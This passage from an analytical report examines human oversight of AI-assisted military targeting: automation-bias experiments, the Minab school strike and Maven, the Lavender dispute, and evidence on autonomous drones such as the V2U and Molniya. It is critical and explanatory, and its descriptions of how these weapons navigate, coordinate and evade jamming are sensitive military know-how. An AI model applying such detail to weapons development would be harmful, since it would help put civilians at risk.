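The more the software does, the less practice and context the operator has when it fails. Cummings and Mitchell note that people can lose awareness through boredom as well as overwork. Adams and colleagues recorded no periods of too little work, but their shifts were busy. None of these experiments required people to watch for hours while nothing happened, which the operator of a munition that can loiter for six hours may have to do.

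Xu and colleagues describe switching between automatic and manual control as one of the hardest moments for a supervisor. Someone who has only been watching may react too late or be wrong about which mode a drone is in. An early version of their display zoomed in automatically on any drone the pilot selected. Pilots took control faster but lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the zoom gentler. The final version lets a pilot steer only one drone by hand while the others continue their inspections, hold position or return home. With armed drones, the others should not be allowed to attack meanwhile, because the only person who could stop them is busy steering.

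### More people, or fewer targets at once

Adding people helps less than the formula suggests, because they have to coordinate. In the last shift at Fort Campbell, two commanders divided the town between them. One felt this reduced the workload, but the other felt it added work, because they had to talk more and it was sometimes unclear whose orders had caused something near the boundary. The researchers measured only the first commander's workload, which stayed normal throughout, though technical faults also left that commander waiting for much of the shift.

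Dividing the job by task may work better, with one person supervising the drones' movements and others judging targets. FPV crews already do something similar when the pilot flies and the commander decides on targets. A force that replaces three pilots with software could have those three people review targets, tripling the time available for each target. Sending them elsewhere would make the swarm cheaper but wouldn't improve the checks on targets.

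The most reliable way to give a supervisor more time is to slow the pace of work. When Cummings and Mitchell increased the events requiring a new plan from 7 to 13 per half hour, drones waited longer in queues and problems went unnoticed for longer. At Fort Campbell, one commander launched as many vehicles as possible for visiting officials, and 16% of the workload estimates in those 35 minutes showed overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift. The visitors probably caused some of that stress. Hunt and colleagues' results also favour adding drones a few at a time.

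A commander can apply this to attacks by limiting how many targets a swarm may propose at once and keeping the other munitions in the air until someone has reviewed their targets, though some targets will escape in the meantime. Waiting four and a half minutes for a decision uses very little of the flight time of a munition with six hours of endurance. Many of the small drones at Fort Campbell could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, so the same wait would use between about a quarter and almost half of their flight.

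## Does a person who approves a machine's target make a real decision?

A person's approval of every strike may not be enough to address worries about AI targeting, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. Armed forces often cite this approval in response to such worries. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Mysyshyn argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. Annett and Giordano (2026) similarly argue in *Losing the Loop* that people must be able to understand, allow, challenge or override a system's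 output.

Suppose software recommends a strike on a building it lists as a barracks, and the strike needs an officer's approval. To make a real decision, the officer needs time to look into the recommendation, and information from a different source. If the software took the label "barracks" from an old database, an officer who checks that database will only find the same label. The officer also needs to understand how the software goes wrong. For instance, it may present a ten-year-old label as if it were as reliable as a new one. Finally, the officer has to be free to refuse, which is hard if a superior expects hundreds of strikes by morning, or if refusals need a written explanation and approvals don't.

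An officer who approves a machine's target has made a real decision if they would probably have refused a wrong one. Approval rates can't show this. An officer who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may be carefully checking software that is right 98% of the time, or may be approving nearly everything without looking. Telling the difference requires finding out what the officer does when the software is wrong.

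### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead an officer to act on bad advice, such as a recommendation to strike a school listed as a barracks, or to miss a problem, such as a bus parked beside the target, because the software raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable than their own judgment.

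Better software can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment* cites a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked 200 recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to look hard at the next one.

### Nine thousand civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants did a timed task in which they identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment* later reused this task.

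After five practice rounds, each person saw ten partly hidden aircraft. They gave their own answer first, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers said the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of switching was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they come to know more. People switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds.

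These effects are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because about half of the advice was right. The task was also very hard for the participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who do barely better than chance have good reason to listen to an adviser. The study is therefore better evidence about who is open to advice from an AI than about who trusts it too much.

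### And 236 cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets. *What is Human in Judgment* compares the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time the researchers measured mistakes, using the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could work out the right answer from the picture.

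| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all the rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The middle row looks reassuring partly because it includes rounds when the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The bottom row, which adjusts for differences between the groups, is closer to what a commander would want to know. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians did so more than one time in six. Because there were so few cadets, their true rate could be from about 4% to 12%.

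The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably much too high. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 rounds with any AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice.

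Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The researchers see this as well-judged trust, and relying more on a tested system is generally sensible. In this experiment, though, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets couldn't have known that, and an officer who hears from a manufacturer that its targeting software has passed every test is in much the same position.

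### From the survey to the targeting cell

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of the same age, so results from the general public probably overstate how often officers would follow it, at least in simple identification tasks. It's less clear why the cadets did better. They were much better at recognising the aircraft, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cause could be military training or the kind of person who applies to West Point. The cadets were still students, so experienced targeting staff could do better or worse.

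The experiment differs from real targeting in ways that probably made it easier to resist bad advice. Participants committed to an answer before they heard the AI's, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the recommendation first. The AI was wrong about half the time, which gave participants reason to stay alert. The picture also showed everything they needed to check the advice, except in the harder rounds, which the researchers therefore left out of their count of mistakes. An officer looking at a roof from above is in a situation more like those harder rounds, because the officer usually can't see who is inside.

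Other differences suggest that real reviewers might do better than the students did. A reviewer may have minutes or hours, colleagues to consult and a lawyer in the room, and knows that people will die if the answer is wrong. Students doing a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit have less reason to concentrate. The cadet study reports that it is the first experiment to measure automation bias directly in a military population, so there is little to compare it with. It also didn't test whether people miss problems when the software gives no warning.

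### Two mistakes in opposite directions

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the incidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error by the automated aid started a chain of human and machine failures, and routine reliance on the automatic settings made it harder to stop. The crews could formally refuse. But if an organisation teaches its crews to treat the automatic setting as normal, a crew member who hesitates is departing from procedure and may have only seconds to justify it.

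Fifteen years earlier, an American crew made the opposite mistake when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. Making crews more suspicious of software in general might therefore prevent accidents like the Patriot incident but cause ones like the Vincennes shootdown, so crews need to know when the software is likely to be wrong.

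### The dispute over Lavender

Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, according to the report. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

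In a footnote, *What is Human in Judgment* draws on later Washington Post reporting to conclude that the claim about reviews lasting seconds was probably incorrect. It says the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike. Neither side in the dispute has released records of how long reviews took or how many targets the reviewers rejected.

If the later account is right, the most important decision comes before a reviewer sees the target. Suppose commanders lower the required confidence from 90% to 70%. A reviewer could then spend half an hour on a target, confirm that the evidence meets the 70% standard, and approve the strike. The reviewer has checked the case properly, but the commanders have already accepted that three in ten such targets may be wrong. Who set the standard, and why, then matters more than whether a person makes a real decision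 about each target.

### AI targeting in the war with Iran

In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that machine learning had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, says this was the first time the US military had publicly acknowledged using AI to find targets for individual strikes.

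AI played a much larger role in choosing targets in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons. Particle News reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans approved the strikes. The public record therefore shows that AI helped choose targets, but not how closely people checked its recommendations.

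### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026) identified the dead by name and counted at least 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. The school stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States, counted the same number of dead and found that two cruise missiles had hit the school. These were conventional missiles rather than loitering munitions, but the same kind of command software can send either to a target.

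Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from unnamed sources. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that an initial investigation pointed to an American strike, and the newspaper reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role.

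Some reports suggest that people ignored warnings. The Decoder writes that the military missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on Iranian targets. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has an obvious interest in the story, although the original report was American. If the report is accurate, these commanders overrode a correct machine warning rather than trusting a machine too much.

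Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives another account from unnamed sources. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the outdated information and didn't compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

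Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but the United States had not formally accepted responsibility by late September, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the databases, did not directly address the databases' flaws and pointed to its analysts' thorough work, according to The Decoder. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

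The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this. CENTCOM received its findings in April, and Egypt Independent reports that an official explained the delay since then by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers. As of 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections in November.

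### Which check was missing?

The reported facts weaken the case that shortage of time explains Minab. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day, and Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. But the school building was a fixed site and had been a school since at least 2016, according to a CNN report summarised by Particle News, so analysts had years to correct the record. Staff could also have rechecked the site in the days before the war, when they would not have had to decide within minutes.

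The lack of independent information explains more. If the official database listed the site as an IRGC facility and Maven relied on that database, a careful officer who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found that they agreed. The officer might have taken that for confirmation, as a commander might when five drones report a label that came from just one of them. A recent satellite image or an ordinary online map would have been an independent source.

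It is harder to say whether the staff understood Maven's limits. Bloomberg's sources allege that some of them trusted it too much, which is almost exactly what researchers mean by automation bias. The allegation doesn't show how many people did so, or whether a more sceptical officer would have found the error. As for freedom to refuse, none of these accounts describes an officer who objected and was overruled, but without the civilian-harm specialists, fewer people had the job of objecting.

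Semafor's sources and Bloomberg's may both be right. People failed to update the record, and software may then have turned it into a recommendation on a list that staff were working through quickly. The most important question for judging Maven is whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. If staff had built the list by hand from the same database, they might have attacked the same building.

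After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information and strengthened its reviews of planned targets. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

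These changes address the most likely cause of the error, since they give a reviewer information that may contradict the record. But once staff are used to seeing warnings beside doubtful targets, they may assume that a target without one is safe to strike. The West Point experiment couldn't measure this kind of mistake, which would be most dangerous for a school that appears on no public map.

### Would people do better alone?

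Defenders of AI targeting can fairly reply that people make terrible mistakes without it. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though they had the correct information available. A tired analyst comparing satellite photos will miss things that software would flag, and software can check every site on a target list against a public map, which no human team has time to do.

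The available accuracy figures support using both. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has probably improved since then. But suppose both look at 100 objects at those rates, and their mistakes are unrelated. The analyst gets 16 wrong and Maven gets 40 wrong, but they are both wrong about only 6 of them:

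$$0.16 \times 0.40 \times 100 \approx 6$$

The analyst and Maven would disagree about at least 43 objects, and each disagreement would be a reason to look again. That benefit disappears if the analyst sees Maven's labels first and accepts them, because all 40 of Maven's mistakes then go uncorrected. So the same software can improve the analyst's work or make it much worse, depending on how the analyst uses it.

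This suggests having analysts record their own judgment before they see the software's, as the participants in the experiments did. That takes longer, and it won't help if the analyst and the software rely on the same outdated record. *What is Human in Judgment* also cites research finding that the best designs get users to verify the output independently, while simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. An officer who sees "barracks, last confirmed in 2015" can check whether that is still true, but is more likely to stop checking if the screen shows only "barracks, 94%".

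To find out whether software helps overall, researchers would have to compare people who use it with people who don't. They could give experienced targeting staff the same cases and intelligence, and let only half of them use the software. In some cases the right answer should be to refuse, including some where a site's official record is out of date. The researchers should count both wrongful approvals and lawful targets that staff turned down, since a team could avoid all wrongful approvals by refusing every target. They should run the test both with equal time per target and at the faster pace at which armies use the software.

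Even a lower error rate wouldn't settle whether civilians are safer, because software could also increase the number of strikes. If staff working without software prepare 100 strikes and 4% of them are wrong, they make 4 wrongful strikes. If software halves the error rate but lets the same staff prepare 1,000 strikes, they make 20. A fair comparison would therefore also need to count the strikes each method leads to and establish whether the additional ones replaced other attacks or added to them.

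The Pentagon could answer a narrower question about Minab by checking its own files to see whether the school was already on target lists that staff had drawn up without Maven. If it was, staff had made the same mistake earlier on their own.

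## What have autonomous munitions and swarms done in combat?

Ukraine has used small drone swarms to attack targets that people picked, and Russia has very probably used drones that picked targets themselves. In the best-documented case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. The evidence for most other cases is weaker, and the most famous one, in Libya in 2020, may not have involved an autonomous strike.

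### How outsiders can tell

The Pentagon can search its own files to find out how the school in Minab became a target. But a loitering munition usually destroys its records when it strikes, so outsiders have to rely on video, wreckage, recovered software, and the accounts of operators and manufacturers.

Video is the easiest evidence to find but usually proves the least. It may show a drone diving at a truck, but not whether a pilot steered it throughout, a pilot marked the truck and let the drone finish the attack, or software found the truck. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually", in an article from The Verge reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook. People therefore tend to see in a video what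 they already expect. *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock onto Faces* (2026) describes a Russian blogger who warned in May that Ukrainian drones were homing in on the outlines and heat of faces, but a Ukrainian channel that watched footage of the alleged strike saw a drone firing a directional explosive charge from about ten metres away.

Wreckage is better evidence, especially if it shows that the drone had no antenna or modem. Such a drone can't receive orders, so nobody could have steered it or called it off. But it may have flown to coordinates that someone entered before launch, without choosing a target. A powerful onboard computer doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target either. Investigators have found the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, in several Russian weapons. It can run software that recognises targets, but it can also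 compare the ground with stored maps or process video for a human pilot.

If investigators can read a drone's software, they may learn which kinds of object the drone was meant to attack. They also need a log from the flight to know what it detected that day. Investigators often work for one side in the war, and outsiders rarely get a copy of the code. The surviving evidence is also biased, because drones that fail to explode reveal the most and may differ from the ones that worked.

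Operators know which mode they switched on, but not necessarily what the drone did after the link failed. Manufacturers know their product best, but their interest in selling it can affect how they describe it. A company may exaggerate a drone's autonomy in an advertisement, then play it down if accused of building killer robots.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a quadcopter that weighs about 7 kg, carries an explosive charge and can fly for roughly half an hour. In late March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, began an offensive near Tripoli against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

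A year later, a UN Panel of Experts reported that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers around the world soon reported that a robot might have hunted people by itself for the first time.

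The Panel's claim was more limited. The word "or" leaves open whether ordinary drones with remote pilots carried out any particular attack. A munition programmed to attack without a link to its operator may also still have had that link on. The Verge noticed this second point, but may have misapplied the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's forces in general. The phrase directly follows a sentence about their Pantsir air-defence systems and seems to refer to those, and it is not a count of people killed by Kargu-2s.

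Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* notes that the remains of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya, but that it wasn't clear who had deployed it. The remains don't show how the weapon was used. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also concludes that the UN report does not establish for certain that such systems killed anyone.

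STM had advertised the drone's machine-learning software as a way to respond to targets such as vehicles and people. After the press coverage, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The company's promotional films support this, since they show an operator picking the target and the drone steering only the final dive. But they don't show what software a crew in Libya was running.

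Kallenborn thought the Panel had heavily implied an autonomous attack. McDonald thought the drone could attack autonomously, but that no outsider knew whether it had. McDonald's reading fits the evidence better, because the Panel published no example of a person or vehicle that a Kargu-2 chose and struck without an operator, though it may have had stronger grounds than it published.

### Swarmer in Ukraine

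Much more is known about Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian forces first used to lay mines in about 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Uses Autonomous Drone Swarm Against Russian Forces*. They later used it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Most of the public information comes from a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which quoted an unnamed Ukrainian officer whose unit had used the system more than 100 times.

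A typical group has three drones, one for reconnaissance and two that drop small bombs. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of the Journal's report, the operator sets the area to search, marks a target such as a trench in the reconnaissance drone's video, and orders the strike. The drones then decide which of them attacks first and when, based on distance and how much battery power and how many bombs they have left. They keep attacking until their software recognises that the target has been destroyed.

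A person therefore chooses each target, but the software decides how much force to use on it. Each bomber can carry up to 25 bombs, so if the software fails to recognise that a trench is already wrecked, the drones may go on bombing wounded men. The operator can abort the attack, but can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a limit that makes the signal harder to detect or jam. An operator who sees a white flag just after a transmission may have to wait almost a minute to send the order to stop.

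Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that other units had flown up to eight drones at once, and that tests had reached 25. Swarmer was preparing a test with 100. The software reduced the crew needed for a mission from nine people to three, which is still one person per drone in the usual group of three.

Swarmer's figures are far higher than the officer's. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One in 2025 that front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations, and the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor later relayed a figure of more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. If every unit had used the software 100 times, it would take 700 units to reach 70,000. That is hard to reconcile with how little swarming RUSI found in Ukraine. Most likely, Swarmer counts every mission that used its software,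 including those with a single drone.

Under Kupriienko's strict definition of a swarm, every drone must know everything about the others and be able to decide without a leader. The company's totals don't show how many missions met that standard. Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that other writers disagree about whether Ukrainian swarms are still in testing or already in regular use. A hundred missions by one unit is too many to call a demonstration, so their use is probably regular but small in scale. Even at that scale, early missions overloaded the drones' networks, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*.

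Larger attacks are often called swarms too, with less justification. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, which struck Russian strategic bombers in 2025, used machine vision and autopilot software, but RUSI calls it only "swarm-like". Russia and Iran have launched Shahed drones by the hundred. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that strategists sometimes call such a mass a "rudimentary swarm", but that soldiers load each Shahed's route before launch. Drones on preset routes don't react to one another.

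### Russia's V2U, with and without a modem

In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence described a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Russian forces were using it on the front near Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. The drone had a Jetson Orin computer and only one satellite navigation module. It presumably navigated by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the ground, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*.

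These early drones also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reported that Russian operators could use this connection to fly the drone by hand. A V2U that hit a truck in the summer of 2025 might therefore have found the truck on its own or been steered there by a pilot, and the wreckage would look the same either way.

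The later drones are stronger evidence. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar compares the recovered versions and reports that V2Us intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other link to the outside. Without a link, there is no control signal to jam, but nobody can call off the attack either. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. Her caution is warranted because she infers this from missing parts, a capable computer and behaviour seen at the front. "Fully autonomous" also needs qualifying, since people still choose where to send the drone and load its pictures of the terrain.

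It is less clear what the V2U can recognise. Its software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely used network that normally sorts objects into categories. Yet Bondar says the drone picks out vehicles, infrastructure and people by contrast, shape and movement, without meaningfully classifying them. If that is right, it may detect a moving vehicle without distinguishing an army truck from a bus. Calibre Defence thinks recognising howitzers and armoured vehicles is very achievable. But both armies drive to the front in civilian vehicles, which a drone could hardly identify as military unless it saw uniformed soldiers get in.

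In May 2025, according to Bondar, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This story came from a Ukrainian news site and is one of the least certain reports about the V2U. V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so these seven probably did too, and an operator could have ordered the attack.

Bondar also suggests that V2Us may track one another by distinctive markings painted on their wings, but calls this an inference that nobody can yet confirm. Drones that coordinated by sight would produce no radio traffic for Ukraine to jam or record, so investigators would have to use film or recovered code to determine whether they were cooperating.

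### Lancets and Shaheds

The Lancet is a better-known Russian loitering munition, and in normal use people choose its targets. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where a crew selects a target and passes the target's position and image to the Lancet. An operator quoted by Bondar described switching on "Ira", an extra AI function for terminal guidance that "takes over and does the job" in the last part of the attack, after the crew has chosen the target.

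ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, also says the weapon has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones. Reports of one such attack suggested that AI took control once the attack had begun. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the Lancet manoeuvred more as if a person were steering it. Their opinion isn't proof, but it suggests that a smooth final dive shouldn't be taken as evidence of AI.

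Shahed-type drones are harder to sum up because Russia keeps changing them. The basic version needs no AI, since it flies to coordinates that soldiers enter before launch. Human pilots fly some other versions remotely. In May 2025, The Kyiv Independent (2025) relayed an Economist report that some Russian attack drones were sending live video and flight data to operators through bots on Telegram, a messaging app. So if a Shahed changes course over a city, a person watching its video may be steering it.

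The following month, Ukraine recovered a Shahed with a Jetson computer. UNITED24 Media reported that experts "believed" the computer allowed target recognition and automatic guidance, but they were guessing from the hardware. One analyst it quoted compared the computer to the seeker in a missile's nose, which would mean it mainly helps the drone hit a target more precisely. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that the first such drone also had a camera and a radio control system, so an operator may have picked the target. Frontliner credits the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, with finding and striking targets on its own, but this describes the drone's intended capability and is little evidence of what it has done in combat.

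### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The clearest case involves the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made largely of foam and plywood. The usual version can lock on to an object that its operator has marked, but doesn't identify it. Russia launched about 2,200 of one Molniya model in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets. Ukraine says that from May 2026 Russia tested Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia that needed no operator in flight.

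On 6 July 2026, about six of them flew towards the city without transmitting radio signals. Russian operators had sent one to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the final target, apparently propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

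Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times, and several other outlets summarised the findings. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believed the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also carried unencrypted Jetson Orin computers, where the investigators found stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the drones were meant to attack. This evidence is much stronger than anything published about Libya, because the missing antennas rule out a pilot and the code shows how the drone could operate without one.

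Nearly all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), reporters photographed the computers inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. But the article has no picture of the drone that killed the three civilians. Neither Meduza nor The Insider mentions a log of what that drone's software detected in the last seconds, so the claim that it had chosen a propane tank is an inference from its programming, though a strong one.

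The city's air-defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The software chose the final aim point, but people had decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The software failed to fly the drone around a building and doesn't seem to have mistaken anyone for a soldier, so more accurate target recognition would not have saved the three people who died. A pilot with a camera and a working link might have avoided the building, but might then have blown up the petrol station as planned.

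Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. It may not have been the first such killing, because Bondar's April report had already linked the V2U to civilian casualties. Investigators could establish more in Zaporizhzhia because the drones came down in a city under Ukrainian control and some failed to explode.

### Ukraine's own AI drones

Ukrainian drones usually come down in places that Russia controls, where Ukrainian investigators and most foreign reporters can't examine the wreckage. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in 2026 that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths from those attacks had been reported. This is weak evidence that nobody was killed, because such deaths would be hard to verify in Russian-occupied Crimea.

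The Hornet, an attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines, shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". In July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described "autonomous attack drones" battering Russian supply routes and showed a Hornet about to hit a van. But Russian photographs of Hornet wreckage show antennas in the wings, and a Russian military blogger cited in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says a pilot can control the drone through a signal hidden among civilian wifi traffic. A pilot, rather than the software, may therefore have chosen the van.

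It is easier to establish that units have autonomous drones than how they use them. In October, NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reported that dozens of Ukrainian units had an autonomous drone called the Lupynis. Some of those units may be using the software only to keep the drone locked on a target that its pilot has marked. According to Meduza, as of August that was still the only kind of machine vision that either side had used on a large scale.

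### Launches, missions and hits

None of the figures for Swarmer, the Molniya or the Lancet is a hit rate. A mission can end with every bomb in an empty field, and a launch can end in a tree. Even a real hit rate means little until its publisher explains what it counts. Suppose a brigade launches 100 munitions that choose their own targets. Sixty reach the search area, 45 of those hit something, and 30 of the things they hit are enemy vehicles:

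| What the brigade could report | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions in the area that hit something | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Launches that hit something | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Launches that hit an enemy vehicle | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Hits that were on the wrong thing | 15 of 45 | 33% |

All four figures are accurate. A manufacturer would probably advertise the first, but the last matters most for civilians. Those 15 hits might include decoys, wrecks, a family's car or one of the brigade's own trucks. The CSIS success rates for automatic steering don't include this last figure.

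Friendly fire would be especially easy to miss. Both armies use civilian vans and pickups, so recognising a van doesn't show which side it belongs to. If a munition drifts off course and destroys one on its own side of the front, the strike may be hard to tell from an enemy attack. A force could find such cases by recording every launch, the mode the operator selected and where contact ended, then comparing those records with its own losses.

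### The cases compared

The last column refers to the evidence about who or what chose the target, rather than whether the weapon was used.

| Case | Who or what chose the target | Could a person abort? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown, possibly software | Unknown | Weak: the UN Panel described a capability but no identifiable autonomous strike |
| Swarmer, Ukraine, from about 2024 | An operator, while the drones chose the order and timing of attacks | Yes, but the order might wait up to a minute | Moderate: a user's account of more than 100 missions, without published logs |
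| V2U with a modem, mid-2025 | Software or an operator | Yes, while the mobile link worked | Weak for any single strike, though the hardware is well documented |
| V2U without a modem, late 2025 | Probably software, in an area people chose | No | Fairly strong: several recovered drones had no link |
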